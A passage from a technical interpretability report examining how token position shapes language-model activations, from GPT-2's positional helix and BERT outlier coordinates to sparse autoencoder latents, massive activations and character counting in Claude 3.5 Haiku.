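The last two rows don't depend on principal component analysis. Phantom oscillations also don't explain why the helix after GPT-2's second layer lies in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original helix. They can occur in any directions, so two unrelated smooth curves in 768 dimensions would almost certainly lie in different spaces.

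The objection is stronger for other models. In the 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica, similarity between position vectors mostly just falls with distance, as it does in a random walk. A plot of its principal components might still show an attractive curve. The spirals that Song and Zhong found in later layers are also weak evidence of a special design, since their theorem predicts slow waves for any smooth positional component.

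### The Swiss roll in GPT-2

Researchers had seen such shapes before they knew that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that activations in several language models form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces. In models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, the surface looks like a Swiss roll (a rolled-up flat sheet) when viewed along the directions of greatest variance.

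The abstract describes these surfaces as part of the geometry of the embedding space and doesn't mention position. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, connected the surfaces to position when they noticed that the shape resembled the position structures in their own model.

Position could easily produce a Swiss roll. If the positional component follows a spiral in two dimensions and content varies along a third, perpendicular dimension, the tokens lie on a rolled-up sheet, with token index changing along the spiral and content changing across the sheet. This fits what is known about GPT-2, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that position causes the roll. Colouring the points by token index would test this directly, by showing whether the colours change steadily along the roll.

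Cai and colleagues were mainly interested in isotropy, meaning that activations spread out equally in all directions. Most activations in these models lie in a narrow cone and have high cosine similarities, but Cai and colleagues argue that isotropy exists once one accounts for the clusters. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) tested a related idea by sorting activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average. This made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it. A Swiss roll would explain the difference, since cutting up a rolled sheet gives flat pieces rather than round ones, but a few coordinates with extreme values would also explain it.

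Average cosine similarity is a poor test of isotropy. In the cooking and sport example, two of the four tokens drawn at random have an average cosine similarity of zero if the same token can be drawn twice, yet 90% of the variance lies along position. *IsoScore* (2021) criticises such measures and proposes another, on which a perfectly even spread scores 1. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT all score below 0.18, so most of their variance is in a few directions, which dominate principal components and clusters.

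### Rings and spirals in XLM-R

Chang and colleagues identified position more directly in XLM-R, a model that attends in both directions and fills in blanks in text from 100 languages. Like GPT-2, it uses learned position vectors. They fed it 512-token sequences in 88 languages and compared activations at every sixteenth index, using 8,000 activations per index.

Chang and colleagues found the position axes with linear discriminant analysis, which takes labelled groups of points and finds the directions that best separate them. The labels were the token indices, so the axes certainly contain information about position. Along some axes the activations form open curves, and along others they form rings, which the researchers call toruses. In three dimensions the activations form spirals. The same axes work for all the languages, so one can estimate a token's place in the text from the plot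 without knowing its language.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the model needs both absolute and relative position. An open curve gives a token's place in the whole text, while a ring gives its place within a repeating window. The angle between two tokens on the ring gives their distance. A spiral combines the two shapes, because it looks like a curve from the side and a ring from above.

Linear discriminant analysis can also turn gradual change into phantom oscillations, because it amounts to a principal component analysis of the group averages after some rescaling. We would expect the open curves from any smooth sequence. The rings are better evidence of a periodic code, because a circle that repeats needs two waves of the same frequency, and phantom oscillations differ in frequency.

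The spirals can also be found without the labels. In a footnote, Chang and colleagues report that the spirals appear in the middle layers when activations are simply plotted along the directions of greatest variance, both within one language and across all the languages studied. A researcher who plotted XLM-R's activations to study meaning could therefore have found these position patterns by accident.

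The position axes hardly change from the second layer until just before the last, so researchers can fit them at one layer and use them at another. They are roughly orthogonal to the axes for language and part of speech, which is an assumption of the distance formula. But Chang and colleagues tested only one model, and they warn that small sets of directions in a high-dimensional space are likely to be orthogonal anyway.

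### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

BERT and RoBERTa also fill in blanks and have learned position vectors, but in these models the same few coordinates have the highest or lowest value in most activations. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran 10,000 movie-review sentences and 10,000 Quora questions through both models. In the base version of BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest of the 768 values in 96.6% of activations. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every activation, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%.

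Luo and colleagues traced these outliers to the position vectors. In BERT, coordinate 557 is also the minimum of the first position vector, but the other position vectors and the token embeddings have no such outlier. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the maximum of nearly all position vectors from the fourth onwards. They think layer normalisation spreads the outliers to all tokens, because after rescaling an activation it multiplies each coordinate by one trained number and adds another, both the same for every token. Some of these numbers are unusually large for the outlier coordinates.

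A RoBERTa model trained from scratch on Wikipedia with position vectors developed an outlier at coordinate 81, while one trained without them developed none. This is good evidence that outliers depend on position vectors, but the second model may have lacked outliers because it had learned so little. Its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first.

Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict token index and found that the outlier coordinates contributed most to the predictions. This evidence is less convincing because they measured a coordinate's contribution as its weight in the probe times its value, so a coordinate with huge values can score highly even if it barely changes with index. Their probes also had no constant term, and a nearly constant coordinate could have served as one.

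This matters because an outlier that comes from a position vector need not tell us where a token is. Luo and colleagues note that the outlier values vary little between activations. If a coordinate has the same value everywhere, it cancels out of the distance between two tokens and has no effect on k-means or PC1. Cosine similarity is different because it doesn't subtract anything. Suppose 767 coordinates are random with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is always 30. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is about

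$$\frac{30^2}{30^2+767}=0.54,$$

although they have nothing else in common. Setting the last coordinate to zero reduces it to about 0.

Real activations behaved similarly. After the first layer, pairs of random tokens in RoBERTa had an average cosine similarity above 0.5. When Luo and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero, the average fell close to zero in both models. After they corrected for this drop, the same word in different sentences had more similar activations than before. Studies that used cosine similarity to measure how much context changes a word's activations may therefore have overestimated the change.

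Setting the outliers to zero also brought similarity scores closer to human judgments. The table shows the best result from any layer on two tests. In the first, the researchers used the cosine similarity between a word's activations in two sentences to judge whether it had the same meaning in both. In the second, they averaged the activations in each sentence and correlated the similarity of the averages with human ratings from the STS-B benchmark.

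| Test | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word meaning (accuracy) | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Sentence similarity (correlation × 100) | 58.6 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 60.6 |

Sentence similarity scores improved on all seven datasets tested, by 0.1 to 5.9 points. The gain for word meaning is small, and each figure comes from the best of many combinations of layer and similarity threshold, so it may partly reflect chance.

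Removing the outliers helped trained classifiers much less. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the averaged activations to predict whether movie-review sentences were positive or negative. Without the outliers, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and rose from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa. A trained classifier can give an unhelpful coordinate a small weight, whereas cosine similarity gives the largest coordinates the most influence whatever they represent.

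## How sparse autoencoders represent position, and how those latents get semantic labels

A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation, including the part that depends on position. If that part is large, training assigns some latents to it. The passages people read to label a latent usually don't show how far into the text they occur.

### Why a position curve needs overlapping latents

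Suppose position moves an activation around a circle of radius 1, with a full turn every 100 tokens. GPT-2's helix looks like this from above, but with longer turns. Four latents, one each for up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on the circle. Two would not be enough, because latents can't take negative values.

The standard training penalty grows with the sum of the amounts. A point at the top needs an amount of 1 from one latent, while a point halfway between the top and the right needs 0.71 from each of two latents, or 1.41 in total. Adding latents in between reduces this total. With $m$ evenly spaced latents, the largest total is $1/\cos(\pi/m)$, for points halfway between two neighbours.

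| Latents on the circle | Largest total amount |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.0005 |

Sixteen latents do almost as well as one for each index, so we expect training to use the other 84 for something else. With eight latents, each is active for 25 tokens in a row and shares half of that range with each neighbour. Its activation plotted against token index is a bump, which repeats on the next turn of the helix unless the helix's climb separates the turns.

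### Positional latents at GPT-2's input

One sparse autoencoder for the input to GPT-2 small's first layer has 24,576 latents. An activation at this point is just a token embedding plus a position vector, so one can run every possible combination through the autoencoder instead of relying on a sample of texts. A simple position score for latent $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i=\max_t\;\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}a_i(v,t),$$

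where $a_i(v,t)$ is the latent's activation for vocabulary entry $v$ at index $t$, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A latent for a single word has a tiny score, because the average includes some 50,000 other entries. A latent that responds to every token around index 60 keeps a high one.

The scores drop off quickly, and only about 50 latents are clearly positional. Most of them are active over a range of neighbouring indices, as in the circle example, and there are fewer of them than the 128 indices in the autoencoder's training texts. (The score would also be high for a latent that is active everywhere to the same degree, so one has to look at the plots as well.)

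If we hold the token fixed and vary the index, a few latents stay at a constant strength, while the positional latents activate more weakly, each over a limited range of indices. So the autoencoder separates position from token identity quite well here, as we would hope given that the two are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2. However, even fifty accurate descriptions of the form "active around index 40" don't reveal that the position vectors lie on a helix.

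### The arrow latent that fires on "leep"

This autoencoder was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, well short of GPT-2's limit. Beyond that point, its reconstructions are worse than a random vector of similar norm. The positional latents respond to late tokens as if they were much earlier ones. Latents for particular tokens become noisy, and some previously inactive ones start to fire. One latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" also fires on "leep", a fragment of words like "sleep", when it appears late in the text.

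The encoder's formula shows how this can happen. At the input layer, a latent's activation is

$$\text{ReLU}(w\cdot e+w\cdot p_t+b),$$

with $e$ for the token embedding, $p_t$ for the position vector, and $w$ and $b$ for the latent's encoder weights and bias. Suppose $w\cdot e$ is 5 for an arrow and 1 for "leep", and $w\cdot p_t+b$ is about −2 at every index below 128. The latent then has an activation of 3 on arrows and 0 on "leep". Nothing in training constrained $w\cdot p_t$ at later indices. If $w\cdot p_t+b$ happens to be 0.5 at index 600, "leep" gets an activation of 1.5 there.

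This is the clearest known case of position producing a false semantic reading. Only the word's position has changed, but anyone who treats the active latents as a list of what the model represents would conclude that the text contains an arrow.

The failure may matter little for current models. Autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of rotary models, don't seem to break down in this way past their training length. Rotary models don't add position vectors, so longer texts can't introduce unfamiliar ones. Even within GPT-2, position is a less certain explanation for similar failures in later layers, where activations contain much more than a token and its position. A little extra training on longer texts might also fix the problem.

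However, position affects latents throughout GPT-2. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* trained an autoencoder on each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and averaged the activations of all latents at each token position. In most layers the average rises and falls about twice over 1,024 tokens, which fits the helix, and in layers 1 to 3 it does so four times. Zeroing or shuffling the position vectors removed the pattern but also damaged the model's predictions. The post speculates that the doubled frequency is linked to positional latents in the early layers.

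### The densest latents in GPT-2

Most latents are active on very few tokens. A latent that is active on a large share of tokens is called dense, and in GPT-2 the densest ones track position.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaces the penalty on amounts with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest amounts for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researchers inspected the densest latents by hand in several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and kept finding the same ones.

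| Pattern | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| Activation increases towards the end of the text | about 40% |
| Activation increases towards the start, leaving out the first token | about 35% |
| Very large at the first token, small elsewhere | about 30% |
| Highest on repetitive sequences, such as lists of dates | about 20% |

The top two latents have ramps instead of bumps. This may be because the texts were only 64 tokens long. Such a short stretch of the helix is nearly straight, and two latents pointing in opposite directions are enough to represent a straight line.

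The first-token latent usually has an activation between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and much smaller values at other tokens. Gao and colleagues could see no pattern in these smaller values, and suspect interference from other activations that happen to point slightly in the same direction. A label based on the latent's strongest examples would be "first-token latent". That label would be correct for one token in 64 but would not describe most of the tokens on which the latent is active.

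### Are dense latents real?

Some sparse autoencoder latents are dense, meaning they are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers disagreed about whether these latents were just a training flaw, and some added penalties to get rid of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense latents correspond to something in the model. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which use rotary position embeddings.

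The main experiment removed all the dense latents' directions from layer 25's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. When the experiment was repeated with the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents removed instead, the dense latents reappeared. Autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result. So, at least at this layer, dense latents come from the activations and not from the training procedure.

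To find latents that track position, Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and projected the activations onto each dense latent's direction. They calculated the rank correlation between the projection and each token's distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They counted a latent as tracking position if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that track position in the text occur throughout Gemma 2 2B, while those that track position in a paragraph or sentence occur mostly before layer 10.

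The paragraph latents didn't respond to newlines that the researchers inserted just for formatting, so these latents seem to track real paragraph breaks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model keeps such information in a fixed direction because it's always useful. For example, a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

This is good evidence that a rotary model has position latents, but the cutoff is low. A correlation of 0.4 means position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent could qualify while mostly tracking something else. The retraining experiment doesn't test the position latents specifically. It concerns a late layer, where many of the dense latents have other functions, such as making the next token likely to start with a particular letter. It also doesn't show that the model uses position. Experiments on how models count characters before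 a line break can answer that separate question. Sun and colleagues say they can explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

Some dense latents look positional but aren't. In the middle layers, pairs of latents with opposite directions are active over long, unbroken stretches of text, and the active one often changes when the topic does. In one text a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent of a pair, the completions often moved towards the topic associated with that latent in the same text. A language model acting as judge could rarely match the completions to topics from other texts. So a latent that is active only in the second half of a transcript may be tracking either position or whatever the second half is about.

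### How a label can miss position

The usual way to label latents automatically is to give a language model some passages where the latent is active and ask for a one-sentence description. A second model then uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active in other passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) did this with passages containing the token in question and up to 32 tokens before it. These passages don't show whether the token was at index 40 or index 100.

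If a latent simply becomes more active towards the end of a text, its strongest examples in a collection of news articles would all come from the last paragraphs, which contain background, reactions and contact details. The labelling model isn't given token positions, so it might reasonably produce the label "concluding remarks in news reports". The label would even pass the usual test, because the second model's passages come from the same articles, where concluding remarks come late.

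Gao and colleagues used a labelling method that checks for position. It takes a passage that activates the latent, cuts tokens from the start for as long as the latent stays active, and tests which of the remaining tokens matter. It then inserts a padding token at the beginning to see whether the shift changes anything. This should catch a latent that depends on a token being exactly first. But the shift is only one place, so it would hardly affect a latent that is active across a 25-token range of positions. Inserting 50 or 100 tokens would be a better test.

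### A variance test for each latent

A more general check is to calculate the share of a latent's variance that token index explains:

$$\eta_i^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big(\bar a_i(t)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(a_i)}.$$

Here $\bar a_i(t)$ is the latent's average activation at index $t$ over many texts. The numerator is the variance of these averages, with each index weighted by its number of tokens, and the denominator is the variance of the activation over all tokens. If every latent in a dictionary scored close to 0% or 100%, the dictionary would neatly separate position from meaning, whereas intermediate scores indicate latents that mix the two.

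For example, suppose four kinds of token are equally common: early arrows, late arrows, other early tokens, and other late tokens. The table shows three possible latents.

| Latent | Early, other | Early, arrow | Late, other | Late, arrow | $\eta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late tokens | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Arrows | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| Late arrows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33% |

The latent for late arrows has an average activation of 0 on early tokens and 2 on late ones. The variance of these averages is 1, and the total variance is 3. Someone reading the examples that activate it most strongly would label it "arrows" and miss that it responds only to late ones.

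Unlike a rank correlation, $\eta^2$ also detects activation that peaks partway through a text. For example, a latent that is active only in the middle has a rank correlation with index of about zero but can have a high $\eta^2$.

The test needs a lot of data, because averages over a few tokens differ by chance. With 128 indices and ten tokens at each, even a latent that ignores position will have an $\eta^2$ of about 10%. Like the positional component, $\eta^2$ includes the effect of any content that always occurs at the same place, though starting each text at a random point reduces this effect.

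A low score can also be misleading. Suppose a latent is never active in the first half of a text and activates at 1 on a random 2% of tokens in the second half. Its activity depends strongly on position, but $\eta^2$ is only 1%, because most of the variance is between active and inactive tokens at the same index. For rare latents, it makes more sense to check how the indices of only the active tokens are distributed. No version of the test would have detected the problem with the arrow latent on texts of up to 128 tokens, since it starts after that.

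### Massive activations

Massive activations, the extreme values that make the first token's activation vector so long, can also occur at other tokens. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error, so a few massive activations can dominate its training. Delisle and Tan show that this affects both which latents researchers study and the score they use to judge the whole dictionary.

The study trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, using Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 128 tokens. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The study trained several autoencoders per model, each from different random starting weights. It measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model's predictions became when that latent was set to zero. A latent counted as recurring in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it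 was at least 0.7.

In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less reliably than latents chosen at random. Of the top 50, 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. Qwen2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models had similar results. But in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, about nine in ten of the top latents recurred.

The instability arises because there are many equally good ways to rebuild a single direction. Let the activation be $a\,v$, where $v$ is the direction of PC1 and $a$ is a positive number. One latent pointing along $v$ can rebuild it. So can a pair that leans away from $v$ in opposite directions,

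$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both latents have the amount $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$. Under TopK, any choice of $u$ and $\theta$ has zero error, so different runs end up with different latents.

The same arithmetic explains why these latents seem so important. If we remove one of the pair, nothing cancels the other's component perpendicular to PC1, and the squared error is $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, or $8.3\,a^2$ at $\theta=80°$. Removing both gives an error of $a^2$. Removing a latent can therefore do a lot of damage even though the model doesn't use that latent's particular direction. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the perpendicular component of each top latent, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This alone reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

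The latents that together reconstruct PC1 make up about 1% of each dictionary, but in the affected models they fill the top of the importance ranking. Their labels can be poor. When one language model labeled GPT-2's 100 most important latents and another tested the labels, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.75 for random latents. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.67 for the most important latents and 0.71 for random ones.

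### 99.96% explained, a third missed

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by the share of variance it fails to explain. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the total variance, and call everything outside PC1 content, as Delisle and Tan do (in this report's terms it still includes some position). The unexplained share is then a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}}=w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}.$$

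The autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{PC1}}$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{content}}\approx\frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction accounts for a share $w_1$ = 99.888% of the total variance, so $1/(1-w_1)$ is about 890. The autoencoder leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, and multiplying by 890 gives 33% of the variance outside that direction. In GPT-2 the factor is 32, and the autoencoder explains 99.6% of the total variance but leaves 14% of the variance outside the direction unexplained.

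The median ratio of content error to total error varies widely across public dictionaries. It is between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, for Llama Scope (a similar collection for Llama 3.1) and for the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, who rescaled every activation to length 1 before training. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope it is 99, but removing the 0.8% of activations that are extremely long lowers it to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. Qwen Scope's training excluded such activations, so its reported scores may be fine for ordinary tokens, even though the dictionary doesn't work on the extreme ones.

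### Training with PC1 removed

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the activation's component along PC1, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model therefore still receives the massive activations, which its attention sinks depend on.

In the seven models where important latents had recurred less often than others, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. The content error fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions also did 44% less damage to its predictions than before.

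For an existing dictionary, one can leave out of the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes at most 4% of latents, and 78 to 96% of the new top 50 recur. Delisle and Tan then tested whether editing five of the top latents could switch a model's verb from "is" to "are" or back. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but with the corrected ranking it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively.

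Another solution is to penalise the amounts. The leaning pair needs a total amount of $a/\cos\theta$, while a latent along PC1 needs only $a$, so a penalty favours the aligned latent. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's TopK autoencoder raised the recurring share from 6% to 95% and barely changed the autoencoder's error. Standard ReLU autoencoders, which already have such a penalty, reached a share of at least 95% in all eight models tested.

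Removing PC1 mostly changes which latents rank highest. It doesn't make the dictionary as a whole reproducible, since only 44 to 68% of all latents recur whether or not PC1 is removed.

### How much of this is position?

If massive activations occurred only at the first token, PC1 would just be a position signal. Delisle and Tan tested this by leaving out the first position and recalculating PC1 from the remaining tokens.

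| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, the first token accounts for almost all of the effect. Ranking the latents of the same GPT-2 dictionaries by their effect on predictions after the first position raised the share of the top 50 that recur from 5.5% to 70%. In Pythia and Qwen, dropping the first token makes very little difference, so massive activations must also occur later in the text.

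The special start token is what matters in Llama and Gemma. Without it, PC1's share in Llama is 98%, and leaving out the first position lowers that share only to 91%. In Gemma, excluding special tokens as well as the first position reduces the share from 67% to 15%.

A second experiment replaced each token's PC1 value in the language model itself with either the overall average or the average for the token's index. The table shows the resulting prediction error.

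| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing PC1 with its average value at each token index avoids all the damage that removing PC1 causes. In Qwen, it avoids about two thirds of the damage. The rest presumably comes from massive activations, which occur at different positions in different texts, so an average for each index can't reproduce them. Position therefore explains only part of the confound, and the size of that part depends on the model.

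PC1 also holds little of an activation's position information. Delisle and Tan trained linear regressions to predict the logarithm of token position. PC1 alone explained 17% of the variance in GPT-2 and 19% in Qwen, probably because it separates the first token from the rest without ordering the others. The full activations explained 99% and 96%, and 83% and 95% with PC1 removed. The regressions may have predicted position partly from the words, since Wikipedia paragraphs tend to begin in similar ways. But an autoencoder trained without PC1 can still learn positional latents, and their labels need the same checks.

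## When position is a quantity the model computes and uses

Old email archives and printed court rulings often have a fixed line width, say 50 characters. To predict the next line break in such a text, a model needs to compute how long the current line already is. A researcher who has learned to distrust position signals might mistakenly discard a direction that tracks this length as an artefact, because it correlates with a token's place in the text.

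### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They rewrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability. Tokens don't include their lengths in characters, so the model has to compute both the line width and how much of the line is left.

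The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, including those in the current token. On the first line of a text, this count is roughly proportional to token index, because a token averages about four characters. But the count restarts on every line, so by the tenth line token index predicts it poorly.

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, with six principal components capturing 95% of their variance. In the first three components, the curve resembles a helix. Since principal components of any gradually changing data look like waves, the shape by itself is weak evidence of how the model works.

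Ten latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. At most counts, two latents are active, and together the ten reproduce the 150 averages closely. The researchers couldn't have named these latents from reading examples alone. They first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they learned what each one tracked only by testing on texts with controlled widths.

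The model builds the character count from rough estimates by several attention heads. A head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output reflects the number of tokens so far in the line times the average token length, with a correction if recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

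### Comparing the count with the line width

Line-break tokens hold the length of the line they end, so a later token can compare its own count with the line width by attending to them. A simplified version shows how one head could do this. Suppose the model represents the count $i$ as the point $(\cos\omega i,\sin\omega i)$ on a circle, and the width $k$ as $(\cos\omega k,\sin\omega k)$. If the head rotates the count by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product, the attention score is

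$$\cos\big(\omega(i+\varepsilon-k)\big),$$

which is highest when $k-i=\varepsilon$, that is, when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the score would be proportional to $ik$, which just keeps rising along the line.

A single circle gives a broad peak. If a full turn takes 200 characters, a count that is 25 characters off still scores 0.71 out of 1. A second circle that turns three times as fast contributes −0.71 at that distance, so the total is 0, compared with 2 at the peak. The extra dimensions make the comparison more precise. Haiku's curve is only approximately made of circles, but waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

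Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align the two curves in this way, each with a different offset. One head alone would produce similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but the summed outputs of three heads differ between the two cases. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, and on real data it predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

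### Changing the count

Three interventions show that the model uses this representation. Deleting the character-count subspace at one early layer greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere.

The researchers then changed the count in a text about 50 characters wide. The current line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten more. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

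$$h' = h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c.$$

The researchers made this replacement at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to control whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining.

The third intervention changes the text. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the break. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mainly ones used in code, lowered it severely. The strings that diverted the heads' attention most also tended to disrupt the prediction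 most.

Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's architecture, so we can't attribute these results to a particular position encoding.

### Token index, distance from a boundary, and order

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes but made little progress. In hindsight, they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. "Position" can refer to several variables, and the table shows how some edits to a text affect three of them for a list item.

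| Edit | Token index | Characters since line break | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a paragraph before the list | Rises | Same | Same |
| Start a new line just before the item | Nearly the same | Drops | Same |
| Add another item on an earlier line | Rises | Same | Rises |

The latents in Gemma 2 that track a token's place in its sentence or paragraph also measure distance from a boundary. These variables are correlated in ordinary text, so a probe for one can succeed by relying on another.

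In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda ran a small experiment to test whether GPT-2 keeps track of which word a token belongs to. Each prompt had a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict whether the word was the first, second and so on. Even among tokens at the same index, the probe's predictions leaned towards the correct word position, especially for early words.

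So the probe wasn't relying on token index alone, but index must have helped. If every word is equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, guessing the most likely word from the index is right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Nanda acknowledges that he didn't balance token index between the classes. He also points out that a token beginning with a space must be a complete one-token word here, so at any given index it is more likely to be a later word. He didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the word count.

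There is better evidence that GPT-2 uses order. Nanda built on earlier research into how the model decides which of two names should complete a sentence. Some attention heads pass on whether the correct name came first or second. This signal still worked when researchers copied it between sentences in which the names had different token indices.

### Retrieving facts by order of mention

If a list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth.", a model could answer "What does Freya eat?" by looking for the fact that mentions Freya. It could also work out that the question concerns the second fact and then retrieve whatever that fact contains. Zhou (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that language models do the latter.

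Zhou recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from one fact to another. Averaging over many lists gives a vector such as

$$v^{1\to2}=\text{average of }\big[h(\text{list, question about fact 2})-h(\text{list, question about fact 1})\big].$$

The people and foods appear equally often in every position, so what remains should mostly be order. Zhou then gave the model a list with new names and foods, asked about the first fact, and added the vector to the activation for that question. If the vector represents order, the model should answer with the second food in that list.

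Across all changes between four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length produced the intended answer in at most 0.01% of cases. All three models use rotary encodings.

Further tests identify which kind of order matters:

- **Names without facts.** Vectors computed from a list of names alone gave the intended answer in at most 3.9% of cases.
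- **Order of names.** In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, vectors chosen by the order of facts worked in 65.3% of cases, and vectors chosen by the order of names never did. In Llama, the figures were 12.1% and zero.
- **Token distance.** When Zhou added filler so that order and distance pointed to different facts, Qwen's answers followed order far more often, by 72 percentage points. The advantage was smaller in Gemma and Llama.

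Order could already be decoded in early layers, but changing it there had no effect. Even replacing the whole final-token activation in those layers with the one for another question did not change the answer. The vector worked only in a range of later layers, and in Gemma its success rate fell from 44% to zero from one layer to the next.

Zhou's general claim is too strong for two of the three models. Enouen and Galhotra ran their activation-copying tests, in which list position and content conflict, on the same models with lists of 20 groups of items.

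| Model | Zhou's vector gives the intended answer | Answer follows place | Answer follows content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 36.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 22.4% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 24.1% | 40.5% |

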